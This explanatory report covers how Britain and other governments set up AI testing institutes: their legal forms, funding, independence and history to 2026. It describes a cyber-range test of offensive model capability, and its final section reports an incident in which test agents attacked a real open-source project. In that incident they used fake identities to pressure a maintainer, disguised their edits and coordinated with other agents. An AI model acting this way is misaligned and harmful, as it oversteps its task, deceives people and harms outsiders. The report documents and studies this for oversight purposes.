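# How governments create and mandate AI safety testing institutes

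## What a government AI testing institute is, and the choices made in setting one up

A government AI testing institute is a public body that mainly examines advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain founded the first such body in November 2023, and more than a dozen governments have since set up similar ones. Official names vary and some have changed more than once, so this report uses "testing institute" for all of them. Ministers or senior officials set up most of these institutes without new legislation.

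A testing institute's basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse of a model's abilities, such as training it to refuse certain requests. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) set out four initial areas for Britain's new institute to evaluate: abilities that could help people with malicious aims, for instance in cybercrime, biology or chemistry; harms to society, such as bias and manipulation; how well safeguards withstand determined attack; and abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

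### An example: the Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, published results from a test named Zero Energy. The test is a cyber range, a computer network built only to be attacked, and it imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months on it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. UK AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the range had stronger defences than earlier ones and, unlike them, no weak path built in for a model to find.

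The question was whether a model, given a goal and no human help, could gain administrative control of the company's research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The repeated runs matter because one success could be luck. If the runs were independent and GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed in all 12 less than one time in twenty.

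It is harder to say how far the result applies beyond this network. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That makes sense for measuring ability, which refusals would hide, but it means the figures do not describe the publicly available versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The network ran automated protection software, but nobody, human or AI, responded to an intrusion. It was small, had no real users, and used none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended, though no login credentials. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the next version will test starting points outside and inside the network separately. On the other hand, a larger budget, better supporting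 software or a person steering the model could each have improved the results, and UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The work on GPT-6.2 Astra was also pre-deployment testing, which is evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. UK AISI had a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model later that month, and the public report followed on 1 December. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, so this kind of testing requires either voluntary or compulsory access. UK AISI relies on voluntary access, which the developer grants by agreement. Compulsory access is a legal power to require a developer to hand over a model or documents for testing.

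### Who can use a finding

OpenAI could use the Zero Energy result because it rates its own models against internal thresholds. It rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and UK AISI said its results supported the company's view of both Astra models. The results mainly support the second criterion, since Zero Energy was a hardened target and the models received only a goal. The first criterion requires many real-world systems, and Zero Energy was a single simulated network.

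Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to the finding with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urging organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

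Ministers also draw on such work. At the end of November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior members of parliament that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his remarks to UK AISI research on the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. That length had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five months.

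Neither UK AISI nor any of these users could order OpenAI to hold the model back because of the finding. This is the difference between testing and regulating. *Public bodies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes regulators as setting and enforcing rules, often through inspection or audit. A tester produces a finding and leaves others to decide how to act on it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that its institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. It defined evaluations as a way to improve understanding, not as a pass/fail test.

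A government could also give a testing institute compulsory access without making it a regulator. British air accident investigators, for example, can compel people to give evidence but cannot ground an airline. They make recommendations, and the aviation regulator decides what to do about them.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023, the developers of frontier AI held nearly all the knowledge of what their models could do. ChatGPT had surprised ministers, and the British government gave its new institute the mission to minimise further surprise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work happened inside the leading companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Companies followed no common quality standard and had no clear channel for reporting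 their findings to governments. Competition law and trade secrets also limited what they could tell one another.

These reasons for outside testing would equally justify using private auditors or university laboratories. The argument for a state body rested on national security. To judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon, an evaluator must know things that governments keep secret, and the department argued that only governments could run such tests. It added that ministers could not write sensible rules for a technology they understood less well than the firms they might regulate. The government was defending a body it had created, so the paper can be expected to oversell the case somewhat, but its claim about verification is hard to dispute, because a company's report on its own model is of limited use to a reader who cannot repeat the test.

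Even with public testers, the government still depended on companies. The department wrote that the institute's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems" and that it would seek this access from the firms. An argument for relying on requests is that developers may share more with a body that cannot punish them, and the department hoped that the institute would become a trusted intermediary. But developers can also refuse, delay or offer less than the testers need. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should not need the laboratories' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Officials were still asking for access on 5 December 2026, when Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, urged developers to open their laboratories to testing, according to CBS News'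 *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

### Legal forms, from weakest to strongest

The table sets out the main options for where a government can place a testing institute. The details of the temporary team and the arm's-length body follow British rules, which other countries match only roughly.

| Form | Who can abolish it | Who appoints its head | What it can demand of a company |
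|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary team | The minister, or it lapses | The minister or a department official | Nothing; it can ask |
| Unit of a department | The minister | The minister or a department official | Nothing; it can ask |
| Unit inside an existing agency | The agency's head, or the minister above the agency | Usually the agency's head | Only what the agency's own law already allows |
| Arm's-length body | The sponsoring department, unless a statute protects the body | Ministers usually choose the chair; their say over the chief executive varies | Nothing, unless a statute adds powers |
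| Statutory body | Only the legislature | Whoever the statute names, often a minister | Whatever the statute lists, possibly nothing |
| Regulator with compulsory access | Only the legislature, where a statute creates it | Whoever the statute names | Models, documents and answers, usually on pain of a penalty |

A temporary team is attractive because it can be set up quickly. According to the British Cabinet Office's guidance, the *Public Bodies Handbook*, a minister can set up a taskforce at will, without legislation, and pay for it from the department's existing budget. Such teams usually last less than three years. Britain's institute began as a taskforce in 2023 and is now a unit of the science department. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it a "research organisation within" that department. The move from team to unit reflects a change in the government's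 intentions more than a change in law. Ministers may announce that a unit is permanent, but a later minister can close it with the same kind of decision that created it.

A unit set up inside an existing agency can use that agency's payroll, laboratories and reputation from the first day, and perhaps some of its legal powers. But the unit also answers to the agency's leaders, who can usually move its staff to other work, and a statute that protects the agency does not necessarily protect a team within it.

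"Arm's-length body" is the British term for a public body that ministers fund and answer for but do not run day to day. The degree of distance varies a good deal. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* distinguishes three types:

- An executive agency has its own management but legally remains part of its department. The minister appoints its chief executive through a civil service process.
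- A non-departmental public body stands outside the department, usually as a legal person in its own right. Ministers normally appoint the chair and the non-executive members, and have a voice in the choice of chief executive.
- A non-ministerial department is a government department without a minister of its own, and usually has money that parliament votes to it directly.

Creating any of these takes longer than creating a taskforce. *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies*, also from the Cabinet Office, requires a fully costed business case and approval from Cabinet Office ministers and, where appropriate, Treasury ministers. A department must also consult the Cabinet Office before closing a body, which makes a hasty closure harder, though much less so than requiring a vote in parliament would.

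A statutory body has that stronger protection because an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its functions, so only the legislature can abolish it or change them. This category overlaps with the previous one, since an arm's-length body may also be established by statute. Ranking these forms from weak to strong tends to hide the difference between permanence and power. An act can make a testing institute very hard to abolish but still let it only request access to models. The regulator in the last row of the table has both permanence and power. The European Union, whose law allows it to require access to models, comes closest to this form.

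The stronger forms have drawbacks. Legislation is slow, and an act that lists the risks to test for may be out of date within a few years. By contrast, a minister can widen or narrow the remit of a departmental unit (the tasks and subjects it covers) in an afternoon.

### Permission to spend, and money

In the United States, even an institute created by statute may lack the money to operate, because Congress usually authorises programmes and funds them in separate laws. An authorisation permits a programme and sets a spending ceiling, but the money comes from an appropriation.

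Suppose that Congress authorises a testing centre to spend up to $50 million a year for four years. This gives the centre a legal basis and a spending ceiling, but no money until Congress appropriates it. If that year's appropriation provides $10 million, the centre can spend only $10 million. If the next appropriation provides nothing, the act remains in force but the centre has no new money for salaries. Congress also often funds programmes that have no current authorisation, so a unit without its own statute can operate for years on appropriations to its parent agency. However, its funding depends on each year's negotiations, and the parent agency may have some freedom to spend the money elsewhere.

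### Four kinds of independence

People who call a testing institute independent may mean any of four things, and an institute can have one without the others.

Independence from ministers depends on whether a minister can tell the testers to study one risk and drop another. The Institute for Government explains that ministers generally set the objectives of British public bodies, so they can usually give such direction, at least in outline. Legal separation is one way to limit this control, but the Cabinet Office also describes expert committees that sit inside a department, are supported by civil servants, and still give advice that ministers do not control.

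An institute's independence from companies depends on its access to their models and on whom it employs. A developer that can withdraw its models has some influence over the institute, whatever the institute's legal form. Staff who come from AI companies, or hope to work at one next, may also give those companies influence, though less visibly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned from the start for companies to lend employees to its institute, which brings in expertise quickly but creates an obvious conflict of interest.

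An institute has publishing independence if it can decide whether, when and in how much detail to release its findings. It can have legitimate reasons to withhold them, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. But outsiders see only what the institute publishes, so they cannot tell how many other evaluations stayed private, or at whose request.

Independence in appointments and budget depends on who hires and dismisses the head and who can cut the money. A minister who controls both has little need to issue instructions. One way to loosen that control is to fund the institute from industry. Many public bodies already live partly or wholly on levies and fees. According to the Institute for Government, 67 of the 295 British arm's-length bodies on which the Cabinet Office kept data received no government funding in 2019/20. A compulsory levy on AI developers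 would spare a testing institute from competing for public money each year, but its income would then depend on how well the companies whose models it tests were doing.

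## The United Kingdom in 2023: a temporary taskforce becomes an institute

Britain's testing institute grew out of a team with a much wider job. In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, which are AI systems trained on very large data sets that can handle many kinds of task. On 24 April Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave this Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the team was to build "sovereign" national capability in the technology, bring it into public services, and work on making it safe and reliable. Safety was largely a means to the first two goals, because ministers thought businesses and the public would not adopt these systems without trusting them. The money was meant for foundation model infrastructure and public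 service procurement, and the government expected the first pilots within six months.

By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety, and Sunak had decided that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research ahead of the summit as a key focus for the coming months. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models for research and safety work.

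On 7 September the team was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluation (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Five days later, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he was spending the money mainly on recruiting AI researchers (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, asked whether the taskforce was now there to reduce risks rather than to create opportunities for the country. Hogarth said no, explaining that it would address national security risks first and the benefits later. Seven weeks later the government took the other two jobs away from the taskforce, so it never got to the benefits.

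### How the taskforce worked

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government, but one that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was administratively part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was responsible for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and ministers answered to parliament.

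The taskforce was closer to the prime minister than an ordinary government unit. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and the government promised him the same "delegated authority" that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the COVID-19 pandemic. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had previously run the prime minister's domestic private office. Such backing helps a new team get quick answers from the rest of government, but the next prime minister may not continue it.

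The taskforce's remit was also loosely defined. In October 2023 a member of parliament asked for the terms of reference of the taskforce and the AI Council, an older advisory committee whose members' terms had ended. In his reply, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, Paul Scully (2023), a minister in the department, described the council's terms but gave none for the taskforce, which he still called by its old name.

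An expert advisory board helped guide the work. Its first seven members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher; and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The government later called it the External Advisory Board, although four of those seven held government posts. Hogarth defended the mix, saying that AI researchers and security officials had rarely worked together on these risks. Harding objected that the board had no ethicists or civil society members, and doubted that AI researchers alone could design good safeguards. Hogarth pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor on the board, and said that more members would follow.

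Recruitment was the hardest part. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. By 12 September the taskforce had ten people with frontier expertise, some of whom, Hogarth told the peers, could have earned ten times as much in industry. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) conceded that it could not compete on pay but argued that "we can compete on mission". The chance to join the only team in a G7 government evaluating frontier models attracted people.

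The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure is crude because one veteran counts for as much as several younger researchers, and it doesn't show whether the team has the right mix of skills. Still, that growth in 18 weeks is impressive for a government department. By the end of October, the taskforce also had 11 outside partners, which filled some of the gaps in its expertise. They included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security firm Trail of Bits.

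To get computing power, the taskforce worked with the data science team in the prime minister's office. It also helped the department and the University of Bristol launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for a new national network called the AI Research Resource. The government later promised the institute priority access to this network, but much of it did not yet exist. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December that the Bristol machine would start work the following summer and that another in Cambridge was a few weeks away (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

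Hogarth's appointment raised a conflict of interest, because he had invested in AI companies. He took the post unpaid, alongside his day job. Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary, went through his holdings with him line by line, and he agreed to sell those that fell within the taskforce's scope. He would receive only what they had been worth when he was appointed, so he could not profit from the role. When the Lords committee asked for details, Munby (2023) replied on 19 October with a summary, but declined to publish the statement she and Hogarth had signed, which she called commercially sensitive. In December Rebecca Long Bailey, a member of the Commons committee, said they would just have to take Munby's word for it, and Munby agreed that this was how the process usually worked in government. The arrangements may well have been sound, and selling the shares cost Hogarth money. But the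 department that wanted him in the post also judged his interests, and outsiders could not check its judgement.

### The summit and the launch

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that governments should not leave safety testing to the developers, who had an incentive to build the best models as quickly as possible. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because he wanted to encourage innovation and thought nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, the government would learn to evaluate models.

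The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Taskforce researchers opened it with short demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. In a separate voluntary agreement, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

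On the second day the government launched the institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the launch as putting the taskforce on a "permanent footing". Hogarth remained chair, the same advisory board continued, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The United States announced its own institute in the same week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and senior executives at Microsoft and Meta welcomed the British institute. Their support was useful because the institute needed their models, but it committed them to little because the institute could not demand anything of them.

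### What moved and what stayed behind

The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the department kept the taskforce's other two jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening national capability, as policy functions. By February 2024, the department had divided its AI staff between the institute and a new AI policy directorate, according to Parallel Parliament (2024).

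The split gave the testers a clearer purpose. A team that has to persuade hospitals and schools to use AI has a reason to play down bad results, and after November the institute's staff no longer had that reason. But the separation existed only inside the department, and its minister, Donelan, still had that reason because she remained responsible both for promoting AI and for the body that looked for its dangers.

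The split also had a drawback, which Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had described to the Communications and Digital Committee in September. He said an organisation can place new technical experts close to the people who will use their work or gather them in a central group, which builds deep expertise faster but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. Lawrence supported the taskforce, but he thought it was receiving a lot of attention for a fairly small investment. By his account, the £100 million was for five years, compared with roughly £7 billion a year for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. He had advised the government on AI for seven years and was annoyed by the suggestion that it had lacked expertise.

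### The founding document

The government set out the institute's remit in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a command paper, which ministers present to parliament but needs no vote to take effect. The same day, Donelan (2023) wrote to the Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure". She largely repeats the paper but adds an argument for having the state test for national security threats. She wrote that such tests could have "legal ramifications for private actors", presumably because a company that handles information about weapons may break the law.

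The mission to minimise surprise concerns what the government knows, so the institute could fulfil it without preventing any harm. If UK AISI accurately warned ministers about a dangerous model and the developer released it anyway, nobody in government would be surprised. The mission suits a body that tests models but does not regulate them.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute three initial functions:

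- **Evaluation.** The institute would develop tests and run them on advanced AI systems, both on its own and with outside organisations.
- **Research.** The department accepted that tests might never show the full limits of a system's abilities or prove that its safeguards work. Researchers would therefore study the science of evaluation, including why evaluators sometimes underestimate a system, and look for ways to make AI safer.
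- **Exchange of information.** The institute would share what it learned with ministers, regulators, other governments, companies, academics and the public. It would also house the secretariat for an international report on the state of the science, which Bengio would chair.

The institute's scope covered openly released models, models that companies keep behind access controls, and systems built for a single task if they could do enough harm. The department also allowed the institute to adjust its activities within the overall mission, so it could change the areas it tested without a new document.

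The founding document was less firm about access to models than the speeches were. Sunak had said on 26 October that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access". Four days later, the taskforce wrote that it had been working with the companies since June to secure that access. The founding document then described access for the institute as a new request, although the companies had already pledged to give the taskforce priority access. The department also hoped to develop processes for companies to act on the institute's findings, but it set no consequence for a company that did not.

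The rules on publication were looser still. The institute would "share the results, as appropriate", but the paper did not specify who would decide what was appropriate, how soon the institute had to report, or whether a developer could object. This wording lets the institute withhold dangerous details, but it also lets it withhold a result to avoid embarrassing a company whose next model it wants to test. Nothing in the public record shows that this has happened. A year later, the AI Safety Institute said it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material.

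### What "permanent" meant

The launch changed little in British law. Parliament passed no act, and the institute did not become a separate legal body. When a member of the Commons committee asked in December about its role in AI policy, Donelan replied that the institute "is a part of the Department" and would support the work as other officials did. The department had described it in November as "a new institution established for the long-term", which reflected what ministers intended at the time.

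The financial promise was more concrete. The department promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade. That is a long commitment for a government unit, whose money usually depends on the next spending round. But the paper gave no figure for the annual amount, and the institute would get the money only if it could show a "continued requirement" for it. The paper did not specify how the institute would show this or who would judge.

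Permanence meant that the institute had no planned end date and would probably be funded for several years. Researchers are more likely to leave a university or an AI company for a body likely to exist in 2030 than for a team that may close after a summit, and companies have more reason to build a working relationship with such a body. But ministers could still change the institute's name, remit and place in government. They renamed it in 2025, and in 2026 a minister told peers that it would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

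### Whether avoiding legislation saved time

Donelan justified this route by its speed. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that an act takes about a year on average and that the next generation of models was due within six months, so "we did not really have a year". She contrasted Britain with the European Union, whose new AI Office, she had heard, would not be fully functional for two to three years.

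The dates partly support her. If ministers had introduced a bill on the day they funded the taskforce, and it had taken the average time to pass, it would have become law in late April 2024. Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that by early February 2024 the institute already had 23 technical researchers and had started pre-deployment testing. If it had waited for legislation, it would have missed the summit and the first round of tests.

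But the government could have built the team and pursued a law at the same time. The taskforce hired its staff under powers that ministers already had, and it could have kept hiring while parliament debated a bill. By the time Donelan gave her evidence, the institute was six weeks old, so a bill in that session could not have delayed its creation. Drafting a bill would still have occupied some of the few officials who understood the subject, and the general election of July 2024 might have ended it before it passed. These are reasons to hesitate, but they are weaker than the claim that legislation would have set the country back a year.

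The European comparison is also weaker than Donelan suggested. She told the committee herself that the AI Office would regulate AI as well as evaluate it, and a body that can enforce rules takes longer to build than a team that can only ask companies for help.

The taskforce moved quickly mainly because it had the prime minister's attention, money from the start and a well-connected director. Munby had also given it its own staff to check recruits for conflicts of interest, so that they could start sooner. An act would not have removed any of these advantages. The lack of a bill was a less important reason for the speed, since departments often set up units without legislation and do not usually hire ten frontier AI researchers in 11 weeks.

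Sunak argued that it was too early to write laws because AI was not yet well enough understood. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), called this view of the science "overly bleak" and said it ignored a large body of research on how AI works and how to reduce its risks. Even if Sunak was right about the science, his argument is much stronger against rules on how developers must build or release their models than against a short law giving a public body the right to examine them, because the purpose of that law would be to supply the missing understanding.

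Such a law would still have needed to define which companies and models it covered, which was difficult. In its founding document, the department called the terms "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" contested and promised to define them more clearly later. Most of the companies were also American, and a legal demand might have made them less willing to cooperate. These were reasonable grounds for trying voluntary access first, but ministers mostly cited timing and the state of the science instead.

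In March 2023 the government had said it expected to legislate to make existing regulators have due regard to its AI principles. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, asked Donelan why it could not do this in a one-clause bill. Donelan answered that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just that aspect of AI, which implied that even a small, useful measure would have to wait until ministers were ready for a broader bill.

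Moving early still brought substantial gains. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024), and evaluated 16 models in its first year. But ministers put off the measures that would have made it hard to ignore or close: a right to see models, a duty to publish the results, and a remit that only parliament could change. In November 2024, after a new government had promised to legislate, the institute's own staff wrote that a statutory footing was critical to getting "the power and independence required" for their work.

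## The United Kingdom since 2024: more money and a new home, but no law

When the institute's staff called for a statutory footing in November 2024, they had reason to expect one. Labour had won that July's election on a manifesto promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, in which a government sets out its planned legislation, repeated the aim later that month in vaguer terms and named no bill. In November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the institute an arm's-length body. By the autumn of 2026 the government had done neither.

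### The bill that did not arrive

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer, partly to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now planned to broaden the fairly simple bill to cover copyright, a very hard issue over which AI developers and the creative industries were in open conflict. Donelan had reasoned in much the same way in 2023.

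The delay explains why the testing agreements stayed voluntary, but not why the institute stayed inside its department. Ministers can set up an executive agency, the least independent type of arm's-length body, without an act of parliament, so they could have sought the Cabinet Office's approval for one in 2025 without waiting for the bill. Yet that June, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* still described the institute as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

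In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025), the junior minister who replied in *AI Security Institute*, wrote that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators, and did not mention the institute. In October a peer asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in another answer titled *AI Security Institute*, described its research and repeated that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. On the same day Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied to a question about mandatory testing that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30 models since November 2023.

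Regulation at the point of use means that the rules apply to the organisation using an AI system, such as a bank or a hospital, and that its usual regulator enforces them. This is sensible for most AI systems, and the ministers said only "most". But the questions were about the few frontier models that the institute examines, often before anyone uses them. A hospital regulator does not see unreleased models, and a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack may never be used by a regulated organisation. None of the three answers dealt with these cases.

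### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025, while the bill was delayed, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Less than four months later, the US government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

The new remit gave more weight to crime and defence. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects would be how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

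Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Hogarth, still its chair, agreed. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) quotes him as saying that its focus had been on security from the start. They were mostly right, since weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control had all been in the founding remit and stayed there. But that remit had also listed harms to society, such as bias, as one of four areas to evaluate, so on paper the institute lost part of its remit. Freedom of speech had not been among the four areas, so ruling it out changed little in practice. The mention of it may have been aimed at the new administration in Washington, which tended to regard work on bias and misinformation as censorship.

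Bias remained regulated because equality law already applies to AI systems, as Lloyd pointed out in October. But that law works mainly after a system's use has harmed someone, and the February announcement did not give the earlier testing to any other body.

Kyle (2025) justified the change in a written statement to parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute*, arguing that the prosperity expected from AI would be impossible unless the government could mitigate the risks. Ministers had said much the same about the taskforce in April 2023. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. Both the statement and the letter informed parliament of a decision he had already made.

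Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to the defence partnership and said little about bias. She argued that frontier models are themselves a security risk in military use because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

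The government gave her an example on the same day, when Kyle announced the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. Another unit, Sovereign AI, had negotiated the agreement, so the institute had not compromised its judgement to get it. But Kyle was now seeking Anthropic as a partner while his institute tested its models. Khlaaf's fear of false clearance is less persuasive as a criticism of the institute itself, which has always refused to declare any system safe. However, a defence ministry in a hurry could treat a test without alarming results as permission to use a system.

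### The move to the Cabinet Office

On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed the institute. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, science and innovation went to an enlarged business department and digital government went to the culture department, while the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, took on AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the institute.

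Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It drives the government's overall AI strategy and looks for opportunities for growth, while the institute does the testing. Despite its name, the new taskforce has a different job from the taskforce of 2023. The new office also houses the core functions of the Cabinet Office, which is probably why one minister told peers that the institute would be part of it. Months later, the institute's own report on the Astra models still placed it in the abolished department.

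Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government called the move a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, she warned that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and distract officials for a long time. DSIT had only just settled down after three years. She also noted that Narayan, now the minister for AI, was split between two departments, neither of which ran the Government Digital Service.

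Her argument is mainly about coordinating AI policy and getting public services to use the technology. The move could well help a small testing unit, because the 2023 taskforce got much of its speed from being close to the prime minister, and Narayan now attended cabinet. But it did not separate testing from promotion, because the Cabinet Office now leads on AI adoption across the civil service and so has the same mix of interests that DSIT had.

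Burnham did not need a vote to move the institute, and a statute would not have prevented the move. UK Research and Innovation, the research funder, has a statutory basis in a 2017 act, and it lost its parent department on the same day. But the funder's functions are still set out in the act, where a minister cannot change them. The institute's remit and the promise to fund it until the end of the decade rested on a paper and a press release from a department that no longer existed. As far as outsiders can tell, the new ministers chose to keep both.

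### Who checks the tester

Six days after the announcement, the institute discovered that one of its tests had gone badly wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, on which staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. The models worked as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps without a person directing them. Staff had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access, since a human attacker would have it. On the morning of 28 July, security monitors detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

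One agent had tried to solve its exercise by attacking people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, then created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people harmful files. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials left behind.

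Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Their review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run. Some agents were building on what others had left, so Mythos 5's rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. No agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that protects the institute's other systems, and none needed to, because the internet connection was already open.

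The institute blamed its own choices for part of this. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by the intended route. Staff had not set up live monitoring of the evaluation. They had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. These faults do not fully explain the behaviour, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

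In response, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, with support from the NCSC, before resuming most of its testing around 1 October. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff might have missed. Later that month, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had ignored the limits of its task. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis.

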